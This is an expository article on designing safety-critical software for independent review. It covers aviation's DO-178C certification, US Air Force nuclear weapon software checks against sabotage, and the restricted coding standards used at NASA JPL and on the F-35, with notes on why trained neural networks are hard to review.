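# Design for reviewability in safety-critical software, and its limits for trained neural networks

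## What reviewers of safety-critical software need from the code

Design for reviewability means writing software so that a competent person or tool other than the author can establish what the software will and will not do. Engineers practise it mainly where a fault could kill people, as in airliner flight controls or nuclear weapon electronics. Well before any review, authors restrict how they write the program so that someone else can work out its behaviour from the text.

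Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, call aviation's established approach "requirement to line of code" engineering. Developers write down what a system must do, and reviewers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it. Aircraft makers now also want to use neural networks, for instance to help with perception in poor visibility, but a neural network gets its behaviour from data rather than from lines of code that someone wrote.

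### From requirements to object code

An aircraft program exists in several forms. The requirements state what the software must do, such as "close the valve when the tank pressure passes 300 kilopascals". A specification is a requirement precise enough to check a program against. Programmers turn the requirements into source code, the text that people read and edit. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into object code, the numeric instructions that the processor carries out. The aircraft runs only the object code, which is the hardest form for people to read.

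*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reconstructs the argument behind DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, and sets out the reviewer's job at each stage. The reviewer compares the software's high-level requirements with what the aircraft system needs from it, and looks for statements that are inaccurate or contradict each other. Where a failure could do more than slight harm, the developer must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to program from, and the reviewer checks the source code against those. Traceability connects the stages by recording which code implements each requirement and which requirement each piece of code comes from. If a piece of code has no requirement behind it, the reviewer will want to know why it is there.

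Reviewers cannot fully determine what the object code does by reading the source code. Holloway and Graydon point out that different versions of a compiler can produce slightly different object code from the same source, so developers have to control their tools as well as the source code. Testers also run the object code on the type of computer that will be used in flight, with both normal and abnormal inputs.

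All this measures the software against its requirements, which may be wrong. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, gives the example of a fuel management system whose requirements describe how to pump fuel between the tanks. Safety depends on keeping the aircraft balanced and the engines running, and a program could follow the pumping rules exactly and still fail to do that. Rushby attributes most software errors to incorrect requirements. DO-178C leaves this problem to a separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft, so even a perfect code review shows only that the software meets its requirements.

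### Who checks, and how hard

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a system meets its safety requirements. In the United States, the authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the applicant is usually the company that builds the aircraft. The two first settle which regulations apply, and the applicant then proposes how to show compliance. The FAA certifies software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the standard DO-178C is an acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only one. An applicant who uses it must meet every objective it sets for the software in question, submit certain documents, and provide the rest of the evidence if the FAA asks.

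A reviewer other than the author may still work for the same company. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the manufacturer do much of the oversight. Rushby grants that this can look like a conflict of interest. The defence is that these engineers know their own systems better than an outsider would, and that the arrangement makes far more people available for oversight. For software whose failure would be more dangerous, DO-178C also requires someone independent of the development team to carry out some of the checks, including comparing the source code with the low-level requirements.

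How much checking a program needs depends on the worst effect its failure could have. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures into five classes and sets a tolerable frequency for each. DO-178C assigns each class an assurance level, from A to E, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. *DO-178C Guidance* from Rapita Systems, a testing-tool vendor, lists the number of objectives for each level.

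| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Tolerable frequency per flight hour (order of magnitude) | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10,000,000 | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
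| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | no limit | 0 |

AdaCore's *What is DO-178B?*, a guide to the previous edition of the standard, uses fly-by-wire software as its example of level A. This software converts the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The passenger entertainment system is at level E. Levels A and B have nearly the same number of objectives, but more of them require an independent check at level A.

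Rushby shows where the seemingly arbitrary figure of one in a billion could have come from. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred such failures to prevent. Each must occur less than once in a billion hours for none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime.

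No one can test software for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. DO-178C does not require such testing, and its objectives all concern correctness. Rushby calls it a conundrum that more evidence of correctness should count as evidence of a lower failure rate. One answer, which he takes from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the extra checks raise the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. On that view, the case for level A software depends heavily on what people can establish by examining it, and tests play a supporting role.

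### Why nobody can promise to review any program whatever

Testing every input is practical only for very simple systems. A routine that reads two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. The FAA therefore treats exhaustive testing of complex systems as impractical or impossible, and accepts disciplined development and checking instead.

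Reviewers cannot rely on a fully general tool to check programs for them. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless that property is true of every program or of none.

Suppose a tool could always determine whether a program will ever release a certain command. For any program P, we could disconnect its outputs and write a new program that runs P to the end and then releases the command. The new program releases the command if and only if P finishes, so the tool could also determine whether any program P ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved no program can solve, so the tool cannot exist.

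Strictly, the theorem concerns computers with unlimited memory. *Real Time Systems Design And Analysis*, a textbook, notes in a footnote that a complete table of the answers is possible in principle if memory is fixed. But a single kilobyte can be in about 10^2466 different states, so the table would be too large to build.

Many particular programs are easy to check despite the theorem, and certification relies on this. The developer must submit code from a class that reviewers and their tools can analyse. Code outside that class does not pass, even if it is harmless, because the burden of proof is on the developer. The industry accepts that some good programs will be rejected as a result.

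Running time is the clearest example. A flight computer has to answer within a deadline, but no method can compute an upper limit on running time for every program, because such a method would solve the halting problem. *The Worst-Case Execution Time Problem*, by Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, describes how designers of such systems avoid this problem by using a "restricted form of programming", in which every loop has a maximum number of passes and a routine may call itself only to a fixed depth, if at all. If a loop runs at most 100 times and each pass takes at most 2 microseconds, the loop takes at most 200 microseconds. The limit for each pass is the difficult part to find on modern processors, where the time for one instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude depending on what ran before it. A static analysis tool calculates these limits by examining the program without running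 it. It may overestimate the time, so it will sometimes reject a program that would have met its deadline, but a sound tool never passes one that could miss it.

DO-178C includes the same idea in its objectives. Holloway and Graydon find that requirements must be verifiable from level C upward, and that level B adds three more objectives on verifiability. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* reports that the developer must also have a written code standard at every level above D. The reviewer can check the code against that standard. An applicant whose program cannot be analyzed has therefore missed an objective, even if no one has found a bug.

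Developers keep safety-critical code reviewable mainly through four constraints, in systems as different as nuclear weapons and unmanned helicopters. They write in a language subset, a programming language without the features that hinder analysis. They bound the control flow, the order in which instructions can run, so that a reader can follow every branch and every loop has a known end. They keep the trusted computing base small, so that few parts of the system must be correct for the safety claim to hold. For some of those parts, they supply a formal proof, a machine-checked mathematical argument that the program meets its specification for all inputs under stated assumptions.

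### A routine small enough to check by eye

Take a routine that guards a dangerous command. Its specification is one sentence: permit the command if consent A is set, consent B is set and fault flag F is not set, and refuse it in every other case. In the programming language C it could look like this, where `&&` means "and" and `!` means "not":

```c
bool permit(bool A, bool B, bool F)
{
    if (A && B && !F) {
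        return true;
    }
    return false;
}
```

Each input is either set or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

| A | B | F | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| not set | not set | not set | refuse |
| not set | not set | set | refuse |
| not set | set | not set | refuse |
| not set | set | set | refuse |
| set | not set | not set | refuse |
| set | not set | set | refuse |
| set | set | not set | permit |
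| set | set | set | refuse |

A reader can check the rows in groups instead of one at a time. Because the condition joins its parts with "and", the result is "refuse" in the four rows where A is not set and in the two where A is set but B is not. In the remaining two rows both consents are set, so the result depends only on the fault flag. The table agrees with the specification in every row.

Reading the code also shows that the table is complete, which the table itself cannot show. The routine has no loop, calls no other code and keeps no state between calls, so its answer depends only on A, B and F, and the eight rows cover every case. If the routine instead counted its calls and permitted every command from the millionth call onward, a tester who tried the eight combinations would get eight correct answers and miss the counter, which is visible in the code.

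### What a neural network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small steps of the same kind. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) describes it as nodes arranged in layers, and in a feedforward network numbers pass only from the input layer, through any hidden layers, to the output layer. Each node multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. A single node can do the job of the consent routine. With 1 for "set" and 0 for "not set", the consents A and B each have a weight of 1, the fault flag F has a weight of −1, and the bias is −1. The output is max(0, A + B − F − 1),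 which is 1 when both consents are set and the fault flag is not, and 0 in the other seven cases.

In practice nobody picks the weights by hand like this. Developers choose the number of layers and nodes, collect examples of inputs with the right outputs, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the weights and biases, usually a little at a time, until the network's outputs come close to the examples. The source code that runs the finished network can be short and plain, since it only has to multiply, add and compare with zero, and much the same code could run a network that did something entirely different. The network's behaviour comes from its weights, which may number from a few dozen to many billions. People cannot interpret the individual weights of a deep network, one with several hidden layers. Bezzecchi and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to traceability, because a reviewer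 cannot connect a requirement to any particular weight.

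## US nuclear weapon software: code an outside team can check for sabotage

Reviewers of US nuclear weapon software have to look for faults that a programmer may have planted on purpose, as well as the honest mistakes that reviewers of airliner software mostly look for. They work from the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (DAFMAN 91-119), a 60-page manual that the Air Force issued in March 2020 and changed in August 2022. It is binding on every organisation that designs, modifies or evaluates software for the Air Force's nuclear weapon systems.

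The manual implements four Defense Department standards, each of which calls for "positive measures". These must prevent a nuclear yield in an accident, deliberate arming or launch without orders, and inadvertent arming or launch, and must keep the weapons secure. The developer therefore has to show what in the design prevents each event. A system that fails certification cannot be used for its nuclear mission. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) noted that three types of aircraft could not carry the B61-12 nuclear bomb until each had nuclear certification, which covers software as well as people, procedures and equipment.

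### From human intent to the weapon

The Department of the Air Force organises its rules around critical signals, which are actions or messages that deliberately help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or make it safe again.

| Critical signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Permits use of the warhead, usually through entry of a code |
| Prearm | Gives the first, reversible consent at the start of a mission |
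| Launch | Starts the rocket motors of a ground-launched weapon |
| Release | Separates the weapon from the aircraft |
| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a fuzing signal will operate the firing system |
| Navigation validation | Confirms the target's location before the fuze can work |
| Safing command | Puts the weapon in a state where the final step would not cause a nuclear detonation |

Each signal begins with an authorised person's action ("human intent") and ends where the weapon system carries out the function. In between, it may pass through processors, data links and many pieces of software. The program office, which manages the weapon system for the Air Force, must trace every critical signal along its whole path. It lists each component, what that component could do to the signal, and what protects the signal.

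A component on the signal's path counts as affecting the signal only if it can interpret the signal or alter it in a way that wrongly activates the weapon or keeps the weapon from returning to a safe state. Alteration does not count if the receiver can verify that the signal is intact and where it came from. For example, a converter that passes on an encrypted prearm signal in a different digital form can neither read the message nor turn it into another valid one, so it has no safety impact and does not need the strictest checks.

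Software that can affect a critical signal, or stop a safing command, is "nuclear critical". An unauthorised command has to travel along the path of a critical signal to reach the weapon, so reviewers can use these paths to find where a fault could do the most harm. Software that never handles a critical signal could still overwrite one in shared memory, so the Air Force applies its strictest check to everything in the same partition as nuclear critical software. A partition is a region of memory that software in other regions cannot disturb. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the nuclear critical part small and separate. The lowest-level routines that start or pass on a critical signal must have no other purpose.

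The Air Force treats a lost arming signal as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem, because the weapon does not work. If a message withdrawing the operator's consent is lost, however, the weapon stays ready when nobody wants it to be. The software must therefore require two distinct human actions before launch or release, but accept a single action as withdrawal of consent. The manual suggests a small separate device that monitors "keep alive" messages from the main processor and deactivates every critical function if they stop. This device is easy to check because it has only one job, and using it leaves designers with less to prove about the main processor's operating system.

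The signals must be hard to produce by accident. If 0 meant "safe" and 1 meant "prearmed", one flipped bit in memory would change one into the other. Developers must use longer patterns that differ from each other in at least three places, so that flipping one or two bits never turns one valid pattern into another. They also must not store the prearm pattern in directly usable form. The software assembles it only after the operator acts, so a malfunctioning program has no ready-made signal to send.

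### Three kinds of check

The Air Force Safety Center, which certifies the software, decides how much checking each component needs. The Department of the Air Force defines three kinds of verification: Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE), and regression testing, which means testing software again after a change.

| | NSCCA | NSATE | Regression testing |
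|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show that the software works as required, and does nothing else that could contribute to a safety violation, whether by accident or malice | Show that the software works as required | Show that a change elsewhere has not disturbed critical signals |
| Who does it | An independent organisation | An independent organisation | The developer, or an organisation that the program office chooses |
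| Tests | The team writes its own, aimed at sabotage and unintended actions | The team may reuse the developer's | The developer's own |
| Tools | The team acquires them separately | The team acquires them separately | Shared with the developer |
| Security of the check | Special measures against sabotage | Industry standard | Industry standard |
| Typical subject | Software that starts, alters or validates a critical signal | Software that carries targeting data, and much weapon test equipment | Updated software that only connects to nuclear critical software |

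Two parts of one system can need different checks. If an aircraft works out its position from two independent sources, such as radar and inertial sensors, the sources may not need even an NSATE. But the software that combines them into a single position would most likely need an NSCCA, because an error there could affect the check on the target's location.

### How a cross-check analysis works

An NSCCA runs throughout the weapon's development. The outside team derives its own verification goals from the system's safety requirements, first general goals and then detailed ones. It must show how the requirements trace to the goals and how the goals trace back to the requirements. The Safety Center approves the plan before the team carries it out.

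The Department of the Air Force requires the team that performs a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) to be managerially, financially and technically independent of the software's developer. The team and the developer may not belong to the same company, whereas much airliner oversight is done by engineers on the manufacturer's payroll. If both are government bodies, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency. A member who leaves the team cannot join the developer's staff on the same program for three years, or for the length of the last software release cycle if that was longer. Everyone on the team also signs a nondisclosure agreement.

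Next, the team assembles its own tools. It uses the same compiler as the developer but gets its copy from the original supplier. The developer provides only what the team needs to reproduce the development environment and cannot get elsewhere. If someone tampered with the compiler at the developer's site, the team checking its output would therefore not automatically receive the tampered copy.

The team keeps its methods, plans and test configurations from the developer, because a saboteur who knew the tests could write a fault that they would miss. For the same reason, fault reports to the program office should not let the developer work out which test found the fault. This must make some accidental bugs harder to fix. When a fault looks like sabotage, the team reports it directly to the Safety Center.

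The team must verify that the system performs only authorised functions, only when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else". It can read code, use analysis tools and run the software. The Air Force considers reading and analysis generally suitable for showing compliance with the rules, but thinks running the software is more likely to expose odd behaviour in a complex system. Final verification takes place on hardware equivalent to the production model, or on a simulation shown to behave the same way. The team must also protect its own work against sabotage, with records of who changed what.

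In the last step, the team compiles the source code it has reviewed and compares the result bit for bit with the program the developer delivered. Without this step, a developer could give the reviewers clean source code and deliver a program with extra code in it. The manual says only that the team "should" make the comparison, but it also requires the software in operation to be identical to the certified version.

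A matching rebuild does not rule out sabotage in the compiler. If the supplier's version contained a hidden fault, both copies of the compiler would insert it into the software, and the files would still match. The Air Force does not certify compilers, but it requires developers to acquire them in ways that keep malicious code out, for example through "blind buys", in which the seller cannot tell that the customer builds nuclear weapon software.

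### Coding rules that leave fewer places to hide

"Nothing else" is a claim about every input and every state of the program, so tests alone cannot establish it. The team has to work out from the code whether the claim is true. The Department of the Air Force restricts how developers may write that code.

All source code should be easy for the team to understand and audit, even if another program generated it. Engineers often draw a control system as a diagram and use a tool to generate code from it. The team may consult the diagram but may not rely on documents and models alone, because a mistake in the code generator or a later edit by hand would appear in the code but not in the diagram.

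The ban on global variables shows how a style rule can expose sabotage. A global variable is a stored value that any routine in the program can read or change. A saboteur could alter the consent routine from the earlier example like this:

```c
int ticks;   /* any routine can change this */

bool permit(bool A, bool B, bool F)
{
    if (A && B && !F) {
        return true;
    }
    return ticks == 86400;
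}
```

The routine now permits the command whenever `ticks` equals 86,400, whatever A, B and F are. If another part of the program adds one to `ticks` every second, the routine will permit the command a day after start-up, and an hour-long test won't reveal the problem. To understand these few lines, a reviewer would have to find every place in the program that changes `ticks`. Without global variables, the routine's output can depend only on its inputs, values it stores itself and routines it calls, all of which a reviewer can find by starting from the routine.

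Developers must also remove unused code, which could otherwise stay dormant until something triggered it. The Air Force prefers to check this with statement coverage, a record of which statements have run during testing. If the saboteur had put the trigger in a separate branch, `if (ticks == 86400) { return true; }`, the statement inside that branch would not have run in the hour-long test, and the record would have shown this. Coverage would not flag the version above, because its last line runs every time the routine refuses a command. Coverage narrows the search, but someone still has to read the lines that did run. Some error-handling code is also impossible to test. It may stay if the developer documents it, but reviewers can check it only by reading it.

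A program may not modify its own instructions or those of any other program, because the running code would then differ from the code the team reviewed. The processor helps enforce this by making the memory that holds instructions read-only and preventing anything from running from the memory that holds variables. If the software detects an unauthorised change to its code while running, it must stop all critical signals and return to a safe state.

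Other rules keep memory use predictable. A routine that calls itself uses more memory with each nested call, so the number of nested calls must have a limit. The program must also allocate all the memory it needs by the end of start-up. If it could allocate more later, the outcome might depend on everything the program had done since start-up, and no reviewer could check every possible history.

For new software, the Air Force recommends only Ada, C and C++, and developers must follow an industry coding standard such as the MISRA rules for C. Assembly language, a readable form of the processor's own instructions, needs approval. Just-in-time compilation, which translates a program while it runs, is unacceptable because the result can differ between runs. The program must also lay out memory the same way each time it starts. With these two rules, the object code that the team compared bit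 for bit is the code that runs, and it runs from the same place in memory each time.

The strictest rule on execution order applies only to software that cancels critical signals or issues safing commands. Such software may not make random choices, assign work to processor cores while it runs, or do anything else that makes the order of execution unpredictable. A cancellation has to arrive before launch or release, whereas a slow arming signal is not a safety concern. If the order of execution could vary, test runs that finished on time would not show that the next run would too.

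The Air Force counts scripts, configuration files and data files as software if they affect how the weapon system operates. Otherwise, a developer could easily evade all these rules by moving a decision out of the code and into a table of numbers that the code reads.

### Where the method came from

NSCCA dates back to at least February 1994, when the U.S. Air Force instruction *Air Force Nuclear Safety Certification Program* required it for critical software components. The checking organisation had to be financially and managerially independent of the contractor, and it looked for ways the software could contribute to an unauthorised launch. The analysis ended with a bit-for-bit comparison under two-person control, so that nobody could tamper with the comparison alone. The instruction replaced regulations from 1987 and 1988, so the practice may well be older.

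The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, a later standard on nuclear certification, adds technical independence. It also lists ordinary independent verification as an alternative to NSCCA for nuclear critical software, an option the current manual does not offer. The Air Force's *Safety Design and Evaluation Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems* (January 1994) covered the design criteria for systems, equipment and software together. Software now has its own manual, which replaced a June 2012 edition.

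### Costs, exemptions and blind spots

An NSCCA takes considerable work, though the Department of the Air Force gives no figure for its cost. A second organisation must follow the project throughout development, using its own tools. If the developer changes nuclear critical software, that organisation must also analyse every component that connects to it. Moving the software to a different processor, or rebuilding it with a changed compiler, requires another NSCCA even if the source code is unchanged.

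The process also rules out the frequent small releases common in commercial software. The Safety Center certifies only complete releases. For nuclear critical software, a program office may not use continuous delivery, in which updates go into service as soon as they pass automated tests. Other software on the same weapon system can change that often if the design isolates it from the nuclear critical software, which may send it status information over a one-way link but may not accept data or commands from it.

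A program office can apply for a deviation from any requirement in the manual that it cannot meet. The manual exempts two kinds of software without a deviation. The National Security Agency certifies its own codes and algorithms, and the Department of Energy qualifies the software it supplies for its own equipment. Both exemptions apply only if the software runs in the same environment in which its makers tested it. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.1G* (2026) describes the wider arrangement as "dual-Agency judgment and responsibility" for the safety, security and control of the weapons.

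Developers who want to use commercial software in a nuclear critical component normally need the source code and must review it as thoroughly as their own. Commercial software that runs essential systems in a weapons facility does not have to meet the manual's criteria if it has been on the market for at least five years and the facility uses it as intended, although the program office should still analyse whether it is suitable.

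The exemption for real-time operating systems matters more. These systems divide processor time and memory among other programs, and they often enforce the partitions that keep other software away from critical signals. Developers need not analyse an operating system's source code if the supplier has sold it for at least five years, fixed defects and added features at least once a year, and changed the core of its scheduler less than twice a year on average. The argument for leaving that other software out of an NSCCA can therefore rest on code that neither the developer nor the outside team has read.

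Hardware is a further gap, because rebuilding the software cannot reveal a hidden feature in a commercial processor. The Air Force requires the outside team to check custom logic chips against their design files. But Borja's *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (2020) warns that the US missile force is moving towards commercial components whose parts come from several countries, and that covert features in them are "almost impossible to detect". It cites a 2018 inspector general's report that found lapses in supply-chain procedures in three Air Force Space Command programs, two of which serve nuclear early warning or communications.

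Some failures have little to do with code. Borja recounts that in October 2010, five launch control centres in Wyoming lost contact with all fifty of their missiles for just under an hour. One analysis traced the fault to a single loose circuit card, which a source code review could not have prevented. The centres normally send a continuous message that blocks launch commands from an airborne backup system, and they could not send it during the failure. Investigators of a similar incident in 1998 had recommended changes, some of which the Air Force never made.

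Nancy Leveson, a specialist in the safety of complex systems, takes a more favourable view of the record. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, she writes that nuclear command systems have had a few false alarms in fifty years but no losses, mostly because of "the very conservative engineering approach". This is her judgement of whole systems, and it does not show how much NSCCA contributed. She worries that designers of future systems will be tempted into using new and untrustworthy techniques.

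### The 2025 rewrite

The Air Force has begun to revise the manual. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* that more than 80 specialists from the service, industry and other parts of government met for three days to rewrite it. A photograph caption in the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) places the meeting in early June 2025 and publication later that year. One aim was to give weapon programs more flexibility. Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the division, promised to help them meet the standards "without slowing you down".

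The new edition does not appear to be out. In July 2026 the Air Force's publications site still carried the August 2022 text, which does not mention machine learning, artificial intelligence or neural networks. Segura writes that the update should keep up with "emerging technology" but does not name machine learning either. Until the new edition is published, a developer who wanted to put a neural network into nuclear critical software would have to meet the existing rules or obtain a deviation. The existing rule on data files is broad enough to include the network's weights.

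## Restricted C, C++ and Ada on the Mars rover, the F-35 and the C-130J

The Air Force requires developers of nuclear weapon software to follow an industry coding standard, but does not supply one. Such a standard defines the subset of a programming language that developers may use. Engineers wrote detailed standards for a Mars rover, the F-35 and the C-130J, both to reduce bugs and to produce code that a tool could analyse. A rule can serve one of these aims without serving the other.

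### Ten rules for C

NASA lost the Mars Global Surveyor spacecraft in November 2006. NASA's *Tools Ensure Reliability of Critical Software* (2011) traces the loss to a software update that went to the wrong memory address and led to a battery failure months later. Earlier in 2006, Gerard Holzmann, who ran the Laboratory for Reliable Software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), had proposed "The Power of 10", ten rules for safety-critical programs in C.

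Most coding standards at the time had well over a hundred rules, some of which only reflected their writers' preferences about white space. Holzmann thought these standards had little effect on what programmers did, mainly because tools could not check most of the rules. He limited his own standard to ten rules, few enough to remember, and worded them so that a tool could check them.

| Rule | Reason |
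|---|---|
| 1. Use no `goto`, no long jumps between routines and no recursion | A tool can map every chain of calls |
| 2. Give every loop a fixed maximum number of passes | No loop can run away |
| 3. Allocate no memory after start-up | The program stays within a known amount of memory |
| 4. Keep each routine to about 60 lines | A reader can take it in on one page |
| 5. Average at least two assertions per routine | The program notices states that should never occur |
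| 6. Make each variable visible to as little code as possible | Fewer lines could have set a wrong value |
| 7. Check returned values and inputs | Errors do not pass unnoticed |
| 8. Make little use of the preprocessor, which rewrites the text before compilation | Ten optional sections of code could produce 1,024 versions to test |
| 9. Restrict pointers, and never use pointers to routines | A tool can tell which data and which routine a line refers to |
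| 10. Turn on all compiler warnings, run a static analyser daily and leave no warnings | Tools catch common mistakes early |

An assertion is code that checks a condition that should always be true. If the check fails, the program must take a recovery action, such as returning an error to the calling routine.

Holzmann put the burden of proof on the developer, as certification does, so a loop breaks rule 2 if a tool cannot prove that its number of iterations has a limit. He reversed the rule for loops that should never end, such as the one that keeps starting a spacecraft's tasks. For those, a tool should be able to prove that the loop cannot stop.

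### Limits on stack, memory and time

A running routine keeps its working values in an area of memory called the stack, and any routine it calls puts its own values on top. A tool can draw a call graph, with an arrow from each routine to every routine it calls. Recursion means that a routine calls itself, directly or through others. Without recursion, no chain of arrows leads back to its start, so the graph is acyclic and the tool can add up the memory used along each chain.

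Suppose the main routine needs 200 bytes of stack and calls A, which needs 100, and B, which needs 300. B calls C, which needs 50. The deepest chain runs from the main routine through B to C and takes 550 bytes, so a stack of that size is enough. If C could also call B, each further round would add 350 bytes, and the call graph would not show how many rounds could occur.

Checking rule 1 depends on rule 9. A pointer to a routine is a variable that holds the routine's address, so a line that calls through the pointer can call different routines as the program runs. The tool may then be unable to complete the graph or prove that the program has no recursion.

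With a stack limit and no allocation after start-up, the program's total memory is the sum of its fixed data, its start-up allocations and the stack. Rule 3 also removes the unpredictable delays that can occur while the program searches for free memory.

Loop limits matter for deadlines. The following code searches a linked list, in which each item holds the address of the next item and the last holds the empty address `NULL`:

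```c
while (p != NULL) {
    if (p->id == wanted) {
        return FOUND;
    }
    p = p->next;
}
return NOT_FOUND;
```

If a fault elsewhere makes the last item point back to an earlier one, and the wanted item is not in the list, this loop never ends. A reviewer cannot rule that out from these lines, because it depends on how other code built the list. A version with a limit looks like this:

```c
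enum result find(const struct item *p, int wanted)
{
    for (int i = 0; i < 64 && p != NULL; i++) {
        if (p->id == wanted) {
            return FOUND;
        }
        p = p->next;
    }
    if (p != NULL) {
        return LIST_FAULT;
    }
    return NOT_FOUND;
}
```

The counter `i` starts at 0 and goes up by one on each pass, and nothing inside the loop changes it. A tool can therefore show that the loop makes at most 64 passes. If each pass takes at most 40 processor cycles, the loop takes at most 64 × 40 = 2,560 cycles. On a processor that runs 100 million cycles a second, that is 25.6 microseconds, plus a small fixed time to enter and leave the routine.

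The limit leaves a damaged list damaged, but the search now returns an error that the calling routine can handle instead of freezing the computer. The search may also report a fault on a valid list of 65 items, so the programmer has to know how long the list can get and put that number where a reviewer can see it.

### The rover's code

JPL (2009) based its C standard on the Power of Ten and on MISRA C, a larger rule set from the car industry. Brian Kernighan and Dennis Ritchie, who wrote the classic textbook on C, were among the contributors. The standard has six levels. The first four contain 31 rules, and the last two add the remaining MISRA rules for a total of 120.

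The new material mostly concerns programs that run several tasks at once, which neither older set covered. When one task needs another to finish first, a programmer might guess how long that will take and make the first task wait for a fixed time. If the other task runs late, the two can interfere with each other. JPL reports that such delays have put spacecraft at risk, and bans them as a way to coordinate tasks. It recommends that tasks send each other messages, and that only one task at a time be able to change a piece of shared data.

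A project that wants to break a mandatory rule must apply in writing to software experts from other parts of the laboratory. Its own managers cannot approve the exception. The fourth level's rules are meant to make code clear enough that any competent developer can follow it without reconstructing the author's thinking. JPL concedes that no list of mechanical checks can fully capture this kind of clarity, and offers these rules mainly as examples.

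The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in August 2012, runs a few million lines of code, and all its flight software had to meet the first four levels. The team accepted a rule only if it addressed a kind of mistake that had caused trouble on earlier missions and if a tool could check it. The team ran four static analysers on the whole program every night because they found surprisingly different problems.

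People reviewed the code too, but reviewers find far fewer flaws once a session goes beyond a few hundred lines. The team therefore left routine checks to the tools and relied on people to find design flaws. In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, it dealt with about 10,000 comments from people and 30,000 reports from tools. About 84% of these comments and reports led to code changes, and the rate was almost the same for both.

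Coding rules help less with the interaction between tasks, and Curiosity has 120 tasks. For some critical parts, the team used a model checker, a tool that tries every order in which the steps of parallel tasks can interleave. The team illustrated the method on a published queue algorithm with a four-page proof of correctness. The model checker found the flaw in about 12 seconds, whereas researchers had spent months trying to formalise the proof before they found that both the proof and the algorithm were wrong.

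### C++ on the F-35

C++ adds many features to C, and each gives a reviewer more to work out. Lockheed Martin's *Joint Strike Fighter Air Vehicle C++ Coding Standards* (2005) sets the rules for the F-35's onboard software. "Shall" and "will" rules are both mandatory, but only "shall" rules need verification. "Should" rules are advice. To break a "shall" rule, a developer needs approval from the software engineering lead and the software product manager, and must document the exception in the file that contains it. JPL's procedure is stricter, because the people who approve exceptions there are not responsible for the project's schedule.

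A routine may have no more than 200 lines of code, over three times Holzmann's limit. Lockheed Martin also limits branching, which it measures by cyclomatic complexity. To calculate it, draw the routine as a graph in which the nodes are statements and the edges are the possible moves from one statement to the next. With *e* edges and *n* nodes, the complexity is

v(G) = e − n + 2.

The list search above has nine nodes:

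| Node | Possible next nodes |
|---|---|
| 1. Set `i` to 0 | 2 |
| 2. Test the loop condition | 3 or 6 |
| 3. Compare the item with the wanted one | 4 or 5 |
| 4. Return `FOUND` | 9 |
| 5. Move to the next item and add 1 to `i` | 2 |
| 6. Test whether the list has ended | 7 or 8 |
| 7. Return `LIST_FAULT` | 9 |
| 8. Return `NOT_FOUND` | 9 |
| 9. Leave the routine | none |

The second column lists 11 moves, so the complexity is 11 − 9 + 2 = 4. For a routine like this one, a quicker way to get the same number is to count the two-way decisions and add one. Some tools also count each `&&` as a decision and would give 5. The number is a rough guide to how many tests the routine needs.

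The F-35 limit on cyclomatic complexity is 20. A routine with a long `switch` statement, which picks one of many cases, may exceed this because such code can be easy to read despite a high score. Hand counts are easy to get wrong. Lockheed Martin's worked example has 17 edges and 14 nodes, which gives a score of 5, but the diagram leaves out the path for the `default` case, which would raise the score to 6.

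Like the JPL standard, the F-35 rules forbid memory allocation after start-up. They also forbid recursion, except in less critical software and in routines for which the developer can prove that the deepest possible recursion fits in the available resources. That proof still gives the reviewer a stack limit, which was the purpose of the ban.

The ban on exceptions has no such allowance. In C++, a routine that meets an error can "throw" an exception. Control then jumps back through the chain of calls to the nearest routine that handles that error, skipping whatever the routines in between had left to do. Any call could therefore exit the routine that made it, without a reader seeing this in the code. Lockheed Martin gives one reason for the ban, "Tool support is not adequate at this time," and does not argue that exceptions cause faults.

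Lockheed Martin kept virtual functions, a C++ feature. They resemble pointers to routines because the type of an object at run time determines which routine a call reaches. Testers must try every routine that such a call could reach. The Power of Ten avoids that work by forbidding pointers to routines.

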